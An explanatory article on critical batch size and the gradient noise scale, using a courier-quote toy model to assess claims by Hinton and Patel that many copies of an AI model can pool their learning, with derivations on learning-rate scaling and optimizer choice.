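# Critical batch size and how fast many AI copies can learn from shared experience

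## How many copies can teach one model

The critical batch size is a limit on how much data a neural network can usefully learn from at one time. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers (billions of them in a large language model), and training changes them in small steps. Each step can use one piece of data or a million. Researchers at OpenAI and Google found in 2018 and 2019 that using more data per step shortened training up to a point, after which extra data barely helped.

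The limit matters for an idea that several prominent people in AI have described, in which many copies of a model learn from shared experience. A company can run one model on many machines at once, because the weights are a file that any number of machines can load. Each running instance is a copy. The copies can do different work and meet different situations, and the company can then train one shared set of weights on all of their experience. Copies that share their experience in this way form a collective. A collective of a million copies has far more to learn from than a person, who learns from their own life and whatever other people manage to explain. But it won't necessarily learn a million times faster than one copy. The actual speed-up depends on what happens within a single weight change.

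### One step with 1,000 copies

Training needs a score for how wrong the model is, called the loss. Suppose a courier firm uses a model to quote delivery times. The model has a single weight, $w$, and always quotes $w$ minutes. At the start, $w = 20$. Deliveries actually take 30 minutes on average, and individual trips vary by about 10 minutes either way. The firm runs 1,000 copies of the model, and each copy quotes a time for one delivery, then records the actual time, $y$. The loss for that delivery is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-y)^2$, which is zero for a perfect quote and grows with the square of the error.

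The gradient is the slope of the loss as the weight changes. With its sign reversed, it gives the direction and size of the weight change that would most quickly reduce the loss. Here the gradient for one delivery is $w - y$. A copy whose delivery took 45 minutes gets $20 - 45 = -25$, so a higher quote would have been better. A copy whose delivery took 12 minutes gets $+8$, which points the other way. The firm averages all 1,000 gradients:

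$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \approx -10$$

and changes the weight once:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\bar{g}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales how far the weights move. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weight goes from 20 to 21. Every copy then loads the new weight before the next round.

Each such change is called a step, or update. The batch is the data averaged into one step, and the batch size $B$ is the amount of that data, here 1,000 deliveries. Researchers measure it in images for an image classifier, tokens (word fragments) for a language model, and frames for a game player. Batch size can differ from the number of copies, since 1,000 copies that each make ten deliveries produce a batch of 10,000. The optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a weight change. The rule above, which just multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, is the simplest one. The same procedure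 works for a model with a trillion weights, with a slope for every weight. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all those slopes in one pass.

Data parallelism splits a batch over many machines and averages their gradients into one step. *Measuring the Limits of Data Parallel Training for Neural Networks* (Shallue and Dahl, 2019) distinguishes it from model parallelism, which splits the network itself over different processors. Model parallelism makes it possible to train a network too large for one processor, but engineers usually have to tailor the network to the hardware. Data parallelism works with any network, and the paper calls it the simplest and most widely used way to spread training over many processors.

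Averaging mostly gives a steadier estimate of the gradient. The true gradient at $w = 20$, which an endless supply of deliveries would give, is exactly $-10$. A single delivery is off by about 10 in either direction, while the average of 1,000 is off by about 0.3, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) makes the same point about real networks, where a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the true gradient.

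A steadier estimate is useful because it makes a larger learning rate safe. Suppose the firm sets $\eta = 1$. With one copy, the quote becomes however long that copy's delivery took, such as 45 minutes or 12. With 1,000 copies, a single step brings the quote within about 0.3 minutes of the correct 30. One copy can reach the same accuracy, but it needs 1,000 deliveries one after another and a learning rate that shrinks from 1 on the first delivery to 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third, and so on. This schedule keeps the weight equal to the average of all the delivery times so far. Larger batches therefore shorten training only if someone also adjusts the learning rate, which is why OpenAI's researchers tuned it separately for each batch size they compared.

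### Why steps wait for each other and experience does not

The 1,000 deliveries can all happen at once, because no copy needs to know how another copy's delivery went before making its own quote. The only limit on the size of the batch is how many copies the firm can afford to run.

Steps are different, because a gradient is the slope at one setting of the weights. At $w = 20$ the true gradient is $-10$. After a step with $\eta = 0.1$, the weight is 21 and the gradient is $-9$. The copies can't measure this new slope until the firm has taken the first step. If the firm sends all its copies out for another round before updating the weight, they will still quote 20 minutes, and their gradients will still average about $-10$. The second round only makes the estimate of the slope at $w = 20$ more precise.

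This hardly matters in the courier example, where one well-chosen step finishes training because there is only one weight and the loss has a very simple shape. In a real network, the slope for each weight changes as the others move, and a learning rate that suits some weights overshoots on others. Training therefore takes many steps, each starting from where the last one ended. Adding copies puts more data into each step, but no step can begin until the previous one is done.

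### Fewer steps, less data or less time

"Learning faster" can mean that the model needs fewer steps, needs less data, or finishes in less time. In human learning these more or less go together: someone who picks up a skill with half the practice also has it in half the time. For a collective, a gain on one measure may not bring an equal gain on the others, as the courier firm's figures show. The times in those figures assume that a delivery takes half an hour on average, that delivery times follow a bell curve, and that computing the gradients takes no time.

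| Copies | Deliveries | Steps | Calendar time | Typical error left in the quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 hours | 0.3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | about 1 hour | 0.3 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | about 1 hour 20 minutes | 0.01 minutes |

Going from one copy to 1,000 cuts the number of steps by a factor of 1,000 and leaves the amount of data unchanged. Sample efficiency, which is how much the model learns per unit of data, stays the same because each delivery contributes as much to the quote as before. Calendar time falls by a factor of only about 500 because the step has to wait for the slowest delivery in the batch. Going from 1,000 copies to a million uses a thousand times more data and saves no steps. It even takes slightly longer, since the slowest of a million deliveries is slower than the slowest of a thousand. The quote becomes accurate to a hundredth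 of a minute, but the extra accuracy doesn't help customers.

Researchers who study large batches usually distinguish between these quantities. Shallue and Dahl measure training time in steps, which they say assumes an idealized system that spends negligible time keeping its processors in sync. OpenAI's researchers plot the calendar time of a training run against the total computing it uses, which is roughly its cost in money. When batches are small, doubling the batch size means running twice as many chips for half as long, so the run finishes sooner at no extra cost. Once batches are very large, adding chips raises the cost without shortening the run.

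Calendar time is the number of steps multiplied by the time each step takes, which includes gathering the experience, computing the gradients and passing the results between machines. Better networking, faster chips and tasks that give quick feedback shorten each step, but they don't change how many steps the model needs. A copy may finish a short coding exercise in a minute, while a copy running a sales campaign may wait weeks to find out whether the campaign worked.

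### The claim that copies can pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize winner at the University of Toronto who helped to popularize backpropagation, argues that copies of a model can pool their learning. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, Hinton (2023) writes that a brain's knowledge depends on the peculiarities of that brain and dies with it. The knowledge can be passed on only if a younger learner imitates the brain's outputs, which Hinton calls slow and painful. Digital machines, however, can run exactly the same model in thousands of places. The copies can look at thousands of different datasets and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes, so, he writes, chatbots "can learn thousands of times more than any one person".

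More recently, Hinton explained the mechanism on a podcast hosted by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, and CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* transcribes the passage. Each copy sees different data and works out how its own weights should change to absorb it. The copies then share these changes, and all of them apply the average. Hinton adds that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. That takes about ten seconds at 100 billion bits per second, a plausible speed for a link inside a data centre.

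Hinton is describing data parallelism. Suppose each courier copy takes its own step, with $\eta = 0.1$, before any averaging. The copy that saw a 45-minute delivery moves its weight from 20 to 22.5, and the copy that saw 12 minutes moves to 19.2. The average of all 1,000 new weights is 21, the same result as averaging the gradients first. In a large network, the two methods match exactly when every copy takes one plain gradient step from the same starting weights. If the copies take several steps of their own before averaging, the results can differ.

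In *What fully automated firms will look like* (January 2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, extended the idea from training data to jobs. He imagined Google with a million AI software engineers and a central model that learns from every customer conversation and engineering decision its copies were involved in, though he was only 25% confident in this picture. He also wrote that merging what the copies learn need not be "a naive process of gradient updating and averaging", and suggested written summaries or direct edits to the weights as more efficient routes. The critical batch size is a limit on averaging, so copies that pool their knowledge another way might get around it.

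Patel put the stronger version to Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company SSI, in November 2025. Patel argued that if copies learn different jobs across the economy while "amalgamating their learnings", the result is a single model that can do every job and becomes functionally superintelligent without anyone inventing a better algorithm. Sutskever agreed that broad deployment could bring very rapid economic growth, but thought it was hard to say how rapid, since the world is large and parts of it move at different speeds. He did not address whether the merging would work as Patel described.

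Hinton's account has drawn objections too. He has compared the copies to 10,000 people among whom "whenever one person learned something, everybody else automatically knew it". An article in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), replies that chatbots in service do not learn live at all. Their developers concentrate the training in the period before a new version comes out. A chatbot that seems to learn from its user is working from a stored record of the conversation, with its weights unchanged. This is a fair objection to the word "automatically", and to any suggestion that today's chatbots share lessons as they talk to people. It does not affect what Hinton says about training, where copies have long pooled gradients routinely. The objection applies more to Patel's picture, since his copies have to learn on the job.

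The same article raises the problem of one copy's data calling for a weight to go up while another copy's data call for it to go down. In the courier firm this happens in every batch, but averaging cancels the pushes from lucky and unlucky trips and leaves what the deliveries have in common. Conflict is a bigger problem when the copies disagree for a good reason. If deliveries take 20 minutes in one city and 40 in another, a model with a single weight will settle near 30 and be wrong in both, while a model with more weights can learn to quote by city. So conflicting gradients are a problem mainly when the model lacks the capacity to represent the difference, and a model with a trillion weights has a lot of capacity.

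Hinton claims that thousands of copies take in thousands of times more data than a person could, but neither he nor Patel says that a million copies would learn a million times faster than one. Hinton's claim can be true even if the extra data do little to speed up learning, just as the courier firm's million deliveries were all genuine experience but 999,000 of them saved no time. Inferring a million-fold speed-up from his claim requires the further assumption that the number of steps keeps falling in proportion as the number of copies grows.

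For small batches the assumption holds up well. Shallue and Dahl found that doubling the batch size at first halved the number of steps a network needed. Further doublings reduced the number of steps by less and less, until a larger batch no longer reduced it at all. The critical batch size is roughly where this decline begins, and it varies enormously between tasks. If a million copies each attempt a task once, they produce a batch of a million attempts. One step might be able to use all of them, or the first few thousand might supply nearly everything it can use. In the second case, the question is what the remaining copies could do instead to speed up learning.

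## The gradient noise scale and the point of diminishing returns

How much data one step can use depends on how much the gradients from different pieces of data disagree. If every copy's experience gave the same gradient, one copy would be enough, but if the gradients vary so widely that their average is hard to estimate, thousands more copies still improve the estimate. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan, Amodei and the OpenAI Dota Team, 2018) defines the gradient noise scale as the ratio of this variation to the size of the true gradient. The ratio gives a batch size beyond which adding more data to each step brings diminishing returns.

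### How much progress one step can make

In the courier firm, a single delivery's gradient has a variance of 100 (its typical error of 10 minutes, squared), and the average of $B$ gradients has a variance of $100/B$. A network works the same way, except that the gradient $G$ is now a list with one slope for each weight. A batch gives an estimate of that list:

$$G_{\text{est}} = G + \text{error}, \qquad \text{covariance of the error} = \frac{\Sigma}{B}$$

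Here $\Sigma$ (sigma) is a table, with a row and a column for every weight, that describes how gradients vary from one example to the next. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual slopes, and the other entries measure how pairs of slopes vary together. The trace, $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries, or the total variance.

The next task is to work out how far the loss falls when the weights $w$ move. Near any point, a curved surface approximates the loss well. For a move of $\eta$ times some direction $V$,

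$$L(w-\eta V)\;\approx\; L(w)\;-\;\eta\,G^{\top}V\;+\;\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\,V^{\top}HV$$

The expression $G^{\top}V$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the fall in loss that the slope alone would produce. The last term corrects for the slope changing during the step. $H$, the Hessian, is a table of curvatures. Each entry is the rate at which the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves.

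The firm doesn't know $G$, so it moves along $G_{\text{est}}$. Averaged over all the batches it might have drawn, the loss after the step is

$$\mathbb{E}[L]\;\approx\; L(w)\;-\;\eta|G|^2\;+\;\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\left(G^{\top}HG+\frac{\text{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

where $|G|^2$ is the sum of the squared slopes. In the slope term the error averages out to zero. In the curvature term it appears squared, so it can't cancel, and it leaves behind $\text{tr}(H\Sigma)/B$, the variance weighted by curvature. The batch size enters the formula only here.

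A larger learning rate raises the gain in proportion but raises the penalty with its square, so the best value lies in between. Setting the derivative with respect to $\eta$ to zero gives

$$\eta_{\text{best}}(B)=\frac{\eta_{\max}}{1+B_{\text{noise}}/B},\qquad \eta_{\max}=\frac{|G|^2}{G^{\top}HG},\qquad B_{\text{noise}}=\frac{\text{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^{\top}HG}$$

and putting that learning rate back into the formula gives the expected fall in loss:

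$$\Delta L(B)=\frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1+B_{\text{noise}}/B},\qquad \Delta L_{\max}=\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{|G|^4}{G^{\top}HG}$$

$\Delta L_{\max}$ is the progress one step would make with an infinitely large batch. $B_{\text{noise}}$ is the full gradient noise scale, in the same units as the batch size $B$. When $B$ is far below $B_{\text{noise}}$, progress per step grows almost in proportion to $B$. When $B$ equals $B_{\text{noise}}$, the step makes half the maximum progress. When $B$ is far above $B_{\text{noise}}$, the step makes close to the maximum progress, and more data adds little.

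The courier's loss has a curvature of 1. At a quote of 20 minutes, the true gradient is $-10$, so $|G|^2$ and the variance are both 100, and the noise scale is one delivery. A single delivery with the best learning rate, 0.5, achieves half the possible improvement on average. Ten deliveries achieve 91%, and 1,000 achieve 99.9%. At 29 minutes, the true gradient has shrunk to $-1$ while deliveries vary as much as before, so the noise scale is 100 deliveries. At 29.9 minutes it is 10,000. As the model improves, it takes more data to measure its remaining error. McCandlish and colleagues expected the same in neural networks, because the gradient shrinks as training nears a minimum while the variance stays roughly constant.

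They also tested the progress formula directly on a network that reads house numbers in photographs. For batches of many sizes, they searched along the batch gradient for the step that cut the loss most. Small batches gave nearly all the available progress early in training, but only larger batches did so later.

### A noise scale without the curvature

For a network with a trillion weights, $H$ would have a trillion rows and a trillion columns, so nobody computes it. McCandlish and colleagues simplify by supposing that the loss curves equally in every direction. $H$ then becomes a single number that cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction, leaving the simple noise scale:

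$$B_{\text{simple}}=\frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

The simple noise scale, $B_{\text{simple}}$, is the variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared size of the true gradient. Whatever the curvature, the expected squared error of a batch gradient is $|G|^2 B_{\text{simple}}/B$, so when the batch size equals the simple noise scale, the error is typically as large as the gradient itself. OpenAI describes the noise scale more loosely as the variation in the data as the network sees it at that stage of training, so that when it is small, a large batch is mostly redundant.

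### From one step to a whole run

Training takes many steps, and the noise scale changes along the way. To extend the result, imagine an ideal run in which every step uses an endless batch. It needs $S_{\min}$ steps, the minimum number. A step with a batch of $B$ makes only $1/(1+B_{\text{noise}}/B)$ as much progress as an ideal step, so it takes $1+B_{\text{noise}}/B$ ordinary steps to cover the same ground. Those steps use $B+B_{\text{noise}}$ examples between them. Adding this up over the run gives the total steps $S$ and the total examples $E$:

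$$S=S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right),\qquad E=S_{\min}\,(B+B_{\text{crit}})$$

$B_{\text{crit}}$ is the noise scale averaged over the run, with each ideal step counting equally. As the batch shrinks towards zero, the data requirement falls towards its own minimum, $E_{\min}=S_{\min}B_{\text{crit}}$. Rearranging gives the original definition of the critical batch size:

$$B_{\text{crit}}=\frac{E_{\min}}{S_{\min}}$$

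The excess in steps, $S/S_{\min}-1$, equals $B_{\text{crit}}/B$, and the excess in data, $E/E_{\min}-1$, equals $B/B_{\text{crit}}$. Their product is always 1:

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right)=1$$

Along the trade-off curve, a training run can take fewer steps by using more data or use less data by taking more steps, but it can't minimize both at once.

| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Data, relative to the minimum | Progress per step, share of the maximum |
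|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × critical | 11 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 × critical | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 × critical | 1.1 | 11 | 91% |
| 100 × critical | 1.01 | 101 | 99% |

Suppose a task needs at least 1,000 steps and has a critical batch size of 10,000 attempts. A collective that makes 10,000 attempts per step finishes in 2,000 steps and uses 20 million attempts. A collective that makes a million attempts per step finishes in 1,010 steps and uses about a billion attempts, which is 50 times as much work for roughly half as many steps.

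The benefit of a larger batch diminishes gradually, with no sudden change at the critical batch size. Doubling the batch from 0.1 to 0.2 times the critical size cuts the number of steps by 45%. Doubling from the critical size cuts it by 25%, from 10 times critical by about 5%, and from 100 times critical by half a percent. Each doubling halves the number of steps above the minimum, so the returns shrink towards zero without reaching it. McCandlish and colleagues note that an earlier analysis by other researchers predicted a sharp change in learning speed, but they observed a smooth one.

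Because the trade-off curve bends smoothly, any single number for the limit is partly a convention. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, a collection of more than 400 training runs with noise-scale measurements, point out that researchers use the term "critical batch size" in several ways. Some follow the original definition, the batch size at which training uses twice the minimum data. Others allow only 20% extra data, which on the trade-off curve corresponds to a fifth of the original critical size. Still others mean the largest batch that can reach a given loss at all, which can be much larger. Two papers can therefore report very different limits for the same task because they define the term differently.

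If the noise scale rises during training, a fixed batch size is too large at the start and too small at the end. McCandlish and colleagues calculated that the best schedule grows the batch with the square root of the noise scale, so that processing one more example saves the same number of steps at every point in the run. The predicted gain was small, about 4% for the house-number network, but some of the measured gains were larger. In particular, growing the batch seemed to lower the minimum number of steps, which the theory does not explain.

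### Reading the noise scale from a training run

Finding the critical batch size by experiment means training a network again and again at different batch sizes. The noise scale is attractive because a single run is enough to estimate it. The method relies on the fact that noise makes a gradient look longer than it is. On average, the squared length of a batch gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|G_{\text{est}}|^2=|G|^2+\frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}$$

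Data parallelism supplies this length at two batch sizes for free, since each machine computes a gradient from its own share of the data before the machines average them. Suppose eight machines process 100 examples each. The squared length of a single machine's gradient averages 5.0, and the squared length of the combined gradient, from all 800 examples, is 1.5. The difference between the two readings is due to noise, so

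$$\text{tr}(\Sigma)=\frac{5.0-1.5}{1/100-1/800}=400,\qquad |G|^2=\frac{800\times1.5-100\times5.0}{800-100}=1$$

The simple noise scale is $400/1=400$ examples. The current batch of 800 is twice that, so by the progress formula each step makes about 67% of the maximum progress. Ten times as many machines would raise this to 95%.

The estimate is sensitive to small errors because it subtracts one noisy number from another. If the combined gradient had come out at 1.3 instead of 1.5, a 13% error, the noise scale would have come out at about 548, a 37% error. McCandlish and colleagues therefore keep separate running averages of $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ and $|G|^2$ and divide the first by the second at the end. Aach and colleagues found that too little averaging leaves the estimate jumpy and too much makes it lag behind real changes. The ratio between the large batch and the small one hardly affected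 their estimates for a language model. Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*, reduce the error further by treating every machine's gradient as a separate sample and comparing all of them, which adds little to the existing traffic between machines.

### Why the learning rate has to change with the batch

The trade-off curve assumes the best learning rate for every batch size, since a larger batch saves steps only if each step gets longer. According to the formula for $\eta_{\text{best}}$, when $B$ is far below the noise scale, the best learning rate is roughly $\eta_{\max}B/B_{\text{noise}}$, so doubling the batch should double the learning rate. Engineers call this the linear scaling rule. It stops working near the noise scale, where the learning rate levels off at $\eta_{\max}$. There the curvature of the loss sets the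 limit, and a more accurate gradient doesn't make a longer step safe. A learning rate of more than twice the best value makes the loss go up on average. In the courier firm, the best rate for one delivery is 0.5 at the start, so a rate of 1 leaves the loss unchanged on average, because the copy replaces an error of 10 minutes with a new error that is typically also 10 minutes.

The linear rule applies to plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Most language models train with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) show why the rule changes for Adam in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*. In their simplest case, every weight has a constant true gradient $g$ and much larger noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the noise sets the gradient's typical size. Each step moves the weight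 by about $\eta/\sigma$ times the noisy gradient. After $k$ steps, the weight has moved by $k\eta g/\sigma$ on average, with variance $k\eta^2$.

If the batch is four times larger and the run takes a quarter as many steps, it uses the same data, and the noise $\sigma$ halves. If the learning rate also doubles, the drift becomes $(k/4)(2\eta)g/(\sigma/2)$ and the spread becomes $(k/4)(4\eta^2)$, both the same as before, so the run ends up in the same place in a quarter of the steps. If the learning rate instead quadrupled, as under the linear rule, the drift would double and the spread would quadruple. With Adam, a batch $\kappa$ times larger therefore needs a learning rate only $\sqrt{\kappa}$ times larger, because dividing by the noise already lengthens the steps as the noise falls.

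The full rule from Malladi and colleagues also adjusts how quickly Adam discounts old gradients. Its two memory settings, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, become $1-\kappa(1-\beta_1)$ and $1-\kappa(1-\beta_2)$, and a small constant that prevents division by zero is divided by $\sqrt{\kappa}$. They tested the rule on image networks with batches from 256 to 8,192 images, and accuracy differed by at most 3%. If $\beta_1$ starts at 0.9, a common value, a tenfold larger batch reduces it to zero. The derivation also requires the noise to be much larger than the gradient, so the batch must be well below the noise scale, and the rule applies only while more copies are still useful.

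The exponent varies in practice. McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate for Adam and a similar optimizer grew with the batch size raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, depending on the task, until the learning rate levelled off. They suggest that the higher powers arise because Adam estimates the gradient's size by averaging over many past steps, so the estimate lags when the noise changes. Aach and colleagues found cases in language and image-generation models where quadrupling the batch and doubling the learning rate produced nearly identical noise-scale measurements throughout training, as the square-root rule implies. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on software for training language models, cautions that knowing the critical batch size doesn't determine exactly how much to raise Adam's learning rate when the batch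 reaches that size.

### How a low learning rate inflates the noise scale

The learning rate also affects the measured noise scale. Late in training, the courier's quote jitters around 30 minutes because each new batch pushes it a little up or down. Suppose the firm uses one delivery per step. With $\eta=0.1$, the quote's variance around 30 settles at about 5.3, so the average squared gradient is also about 5.3 and the noise scale is $100/5.3$, or about 19 deliveries. With $\eta=0.01$, the average squared gradient is only about 0.5, and the noise scale is about 199. The deliveries are the same in both cases, but the lower learning rate lets the quote settle closer to the bottom of the loss, where the gradient is small compared with its noise.

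McCandlish and colleagues call this effect the temperature of training, by analogy with a particle that jumps higher up the walls of a valley when it is hot. For plain gradient descent with small batches, the temperature is roughly the learning rate divided by the batch size, and the noise scale is inversely proportional to it. They checked this on the house-number network and on a language model trained with Adam. For a short stretch of training, they cut the temperature by a factor of 16 by lowering the learning rate, raising the batch size, or both. In every case the noise scale rose about 16-fold, then fell back when they restored the original settings.

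The effect is just as visible in modern language models. Aach and colleagues trained the same network on the same text at a fixed batch size, changed the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16, and saw the measured noise scale change by nearly a factor of ten. Runs with well-chosen learning rates agreed with one another, even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16. A noise scale is therefore informative only if it comes from a run with a well-chosen learning rate. A lab that measured it on a badly tuned run could overestimate by a factor of ten how many copies its network can usefully learn from.

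### Where the theory could fail

The derivation assumes the learning rate that cuts the loss most on the next step, but this greedy choice isn't necessarily the best one over thousands of steps. McCandlish and colleagues approximated it by computing a nearly exact gradient and searching for the best step length each time. The first few steps cut the loss a lot, but the steps soon became tiny and progress almost stopped. With an ordinary fixed learning rate, training settled into steps about twice as long as the greedy optimum. The team still found that the trade-off curve fitted most full training runs well, which suggests that the theory correctly predicts the relative speed of different batch sizes even though it misdescribes the individual steps.

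A more serious problem is uneven curvature. The simple noise scale assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction, but in real networks it curves far more steeply in some directions than in others. Consider a network with two weights whose gradients each have a noise variance of 1, but where the loss curves 100 times more steeply along the first weight. If the true gradient is 1 along the steep weight and 0 along the shallow one, the full noise scale is $101/100$, or about 1. If the true gradient is instead 1 along the shallow weight and 0 along the steep one, the full noise scale is $101/1=101$, because noise along the steep weight still raises the loss a lot while the true gradient lies along the shallow one. The simple noise scale is 2 in both cases, so it can be too high or too low, and the measurement doesn't show which.

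McCandlish and colleagues knew that the assumption was unrealistic, but in their tests the two noise scales usually differed by only a small factor. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, doubt that this is reliable. They argue that even if the simple noise scale rises and falls with the true limit, engineers need an actual batch size, and no one has shown that a fixed factor converts the noise scale into the limit. They found that the simple noise scale was far below the limit they measured in language models, and Aach and colleagues found a smaller underestimate.

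The theory also assumes plain gradient descent. Naganuma and colleagues derived different noise scales for optimizers that use only the sign of each weight's gradient and for Muon, a newer optimizer that treats whole tables of weights in a similar way. For the sign-based optimizers, the guaranteed progress is $(1-\sqrt{B'/B})^2$ of the maximum, where $B'$ is the new noise scale. At a batch size 100 times the noise scale, this is 81%, compared with 99% for plain gradient descent. This is a lower bound, so the actual shortfall may be smaller, but returns could fade more slowly for these optimizers than the table above implies.

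Two other assumptions seem less worrying. The theory approximates the loss only up to its curvature, but McCandlish and colleagues expect finer changes in shape to matter less because each step is short. The theory also covers only the loss on training data, and some researchers had reported that networks trained with large batches do worse on new data. Google's large-batch study, from the same period, found no such gap once its researchers tuned the training settings properly.

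The assumption most likely to fail for copies that learn from their own work is that examples are independent. The variance of an average falls as $1/B$ only if each example's error is unrelated to the others. Copies that work at the same time on similar jobs, with the same weights, tend to share errors. Suppose all the courier copies work in one city on one day, and the weather shifts every trip that day by the same amount, typically a minute. This shared shift accounts for only 1% of the variance in delivery times, but averaging can't remove it. The average of a million deliveries on that day would be off by about a minute, which is no more accurate than the average of a hundred independent deliveries.

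If the noise scale is 1,000 deliveries and the copies share 1% of their variance in this way, even an unlimited number of copies reaches only about 9% of the maximum progress per step, so training takes 11 times the minimum number of steps. With independent deliveries, a million copies would reach 99.9%. If the shared error is the same at every step because the copies never leave one city, more steps won't remove it either, and the model will learn that city's delivery times and use them everywhere.

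Shared errors also distort the estimate of the noise scale. At a quote of 29.9 minutes, the noise scale is 10,000 independent deliveries. But when all the deliveries come from one city on a single day, every machine's gradient contains the same weather effect, and the calculation treats that effect as part of the true gradient. The firm would typically estimate a noise scale of about 100 deliveries. This is a fair guide to how many copies are useful in that city on that day, but it is far too low for copies spread across different cities and days.

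## What sets the smallest possible number of training steps

A collective with unlimited copies could remove the noise from every gradient, but it would still need a minimum number of steps, because even an exact gradient gives the slope only at the current weights. That minimum depends on the shape of the loss and on the optimizer.

### A bowl that is steep one way and shallow the other

Suppose the courier firm's model now has two weights, a quote for trips within the town and a quote for trips to outlying villages. Out of every 100 deliveries, 99 stay in town and take 30 minutes on average, and one goes to a village and takes 60. Both quotes start at 20 minutes. Averaged over all deliveries, and leaving out a constant, the loss is

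$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}(0.99)(w_{\text{town}}-30)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.01)(w_{\text{village}}-60)^2$$

This is a two-dimensional bowl that curves 99 times more steeply along the town weight than along the village weight, because the village weight affects only one delivery in 100. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, $\kappa$ (kappa).

The exact gradient at the start is $-9.9$ for the town quote and $-0.4$ for the village quote, and the same learning rate multiplies both. At any rate above about 2.02, the town quote overshoots by more each step and training diverges. The best constant rate is 2. In the first two steps at that rate, the town quote goes from 20 to 39.8 to 20.4, while the village quote goes from 20 to 20.8 to 21.6. Both errors shrink by 2% per step, so it takes 228 steps to cut them to 1% of their starting size.

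More copies don't reduce the minimum number of steps. A million copies would make about 10,000 village trips in the first round, and the average of those trips is accurate to about 0.1 minutes. The first batch therefore has enough data to work out the right quote, but plain gradient descent still needs 228 steps to get close to it.

In general, each step with an exact gradient and the best constant learning rate removes about $2/\kappa$ of the error, so cutting the error a hundredfold takes about $2.3\kappa$ steps. At least in a model like this one, where each kind of experience has its own weight, the number of steps grows in proportion to how rare the rarest kind is.

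### Better update rules

Momentum is a common improvement. The optimizer keeps a running total of past gradients, $m$, and moves the weights along the total:

$$m_{\text{new}}=\beta m+g,\qquad w_{\text{new}}=w-\eta\,m_{\text{new}}$$

The village gradient builds up because it points the same way at every step, while much of the town gradient cancels because it keeps changing sign. With $\eta=3$ and $\beta=0.68$, both errors fall below 1% of their starting size in 36 steps instead of 228. With well-chosen settings, the number of steps grows roughly with the square root of the condition number.

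Preconditioning rescales the gradient separately in each direction. If the firm divides each slope by its curvature, the village gradient becomes 100 times larger, the town gradient barely changes, and both quotes are correct after one step. This is Newton's method, which is impractical for a large network because nobody can compute the full table of curvatures. Practical optimizers use cruder divisors. Adam, for example, divides by the typical gradient size. In the courier bowl, the noise in each slope has a standard deviation proportional to the square root of the curvature, so when noise dominates, Adam in effect divides by roughly that square root.

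The table gives the number of steps that cut both errors to 1% with exact gradients and the best constant learning rate.

| Update rule | 1 village trip in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 21 | 228 | 2,301 |
| Divide by the square root of the curvature | 7 | 23 | 73 |
| Divide by the curvature | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The minimum number of steps therefore depends on both the task and the optimizer. A better optimizer can greatly reduce it without adding copies.

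### How noise limits the better rules

These rules work less well on small batches. Suppose the firm divides by the curvature but uses only 100 deliveries per step. On average one of those is a village trip, and often none are. Dividing by the curvature magnifies the noise in the village slope 100-fold, and after one full step the village quote is typically off by about 41 minutes, no better than the 40 minutes it started with. With a million deliveries, it is off by about 0.4 minutes after the same step. With small batches the firm has to take short steps whatever rule it uses, and the noise then determines how long training takes.

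Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, analysed this trade-off with a noisy quadratic model, which is a bowl like the courier's with many more directions. Direction $i$ has curvature $h_i$ and single-example gradient noise with variance $c_i$. With a learning rate $\eta$ and a batch of $B$ examples, the expected loss in that direction after $t$ steps is

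$$(1-\eta h_i)^{2t}\,\ell_i(0)+\left(1-(1-\eta h_i)^{2t}\right)\frac{\eta\,c_i}{2B(2-\eta h_i)}$$

where $\ell_i(0)$ is the starting loss. The first term is the original error, which dies away at a speed set by the curvature and doesn't depend on the batch size. The second term is the jitter that noise keeps adding, and it shrinks as the batch grows.

This formula explains the bend in the curve of steps against batch size. When the batch is small, the jitter stays below the target loss only if the learning rate is low, so training is slow. The linear scaling rule holds from there until the learning rate reaches its ceiling of about $2/h_{\max}$, where $h_{\max}$ is the steepest curvature. A rough calculation, which adds up the jitter in all directions and sets it equal to the target loss $\varepsilon$, puts the bend at

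$$B\approx\frac{\sum_i c_i}{2\,h_{\max}\,\varepsilon}$$

More noise or a stricter target moves the bend to larger batches, and a steeper worst direction moves it to smaller ones.

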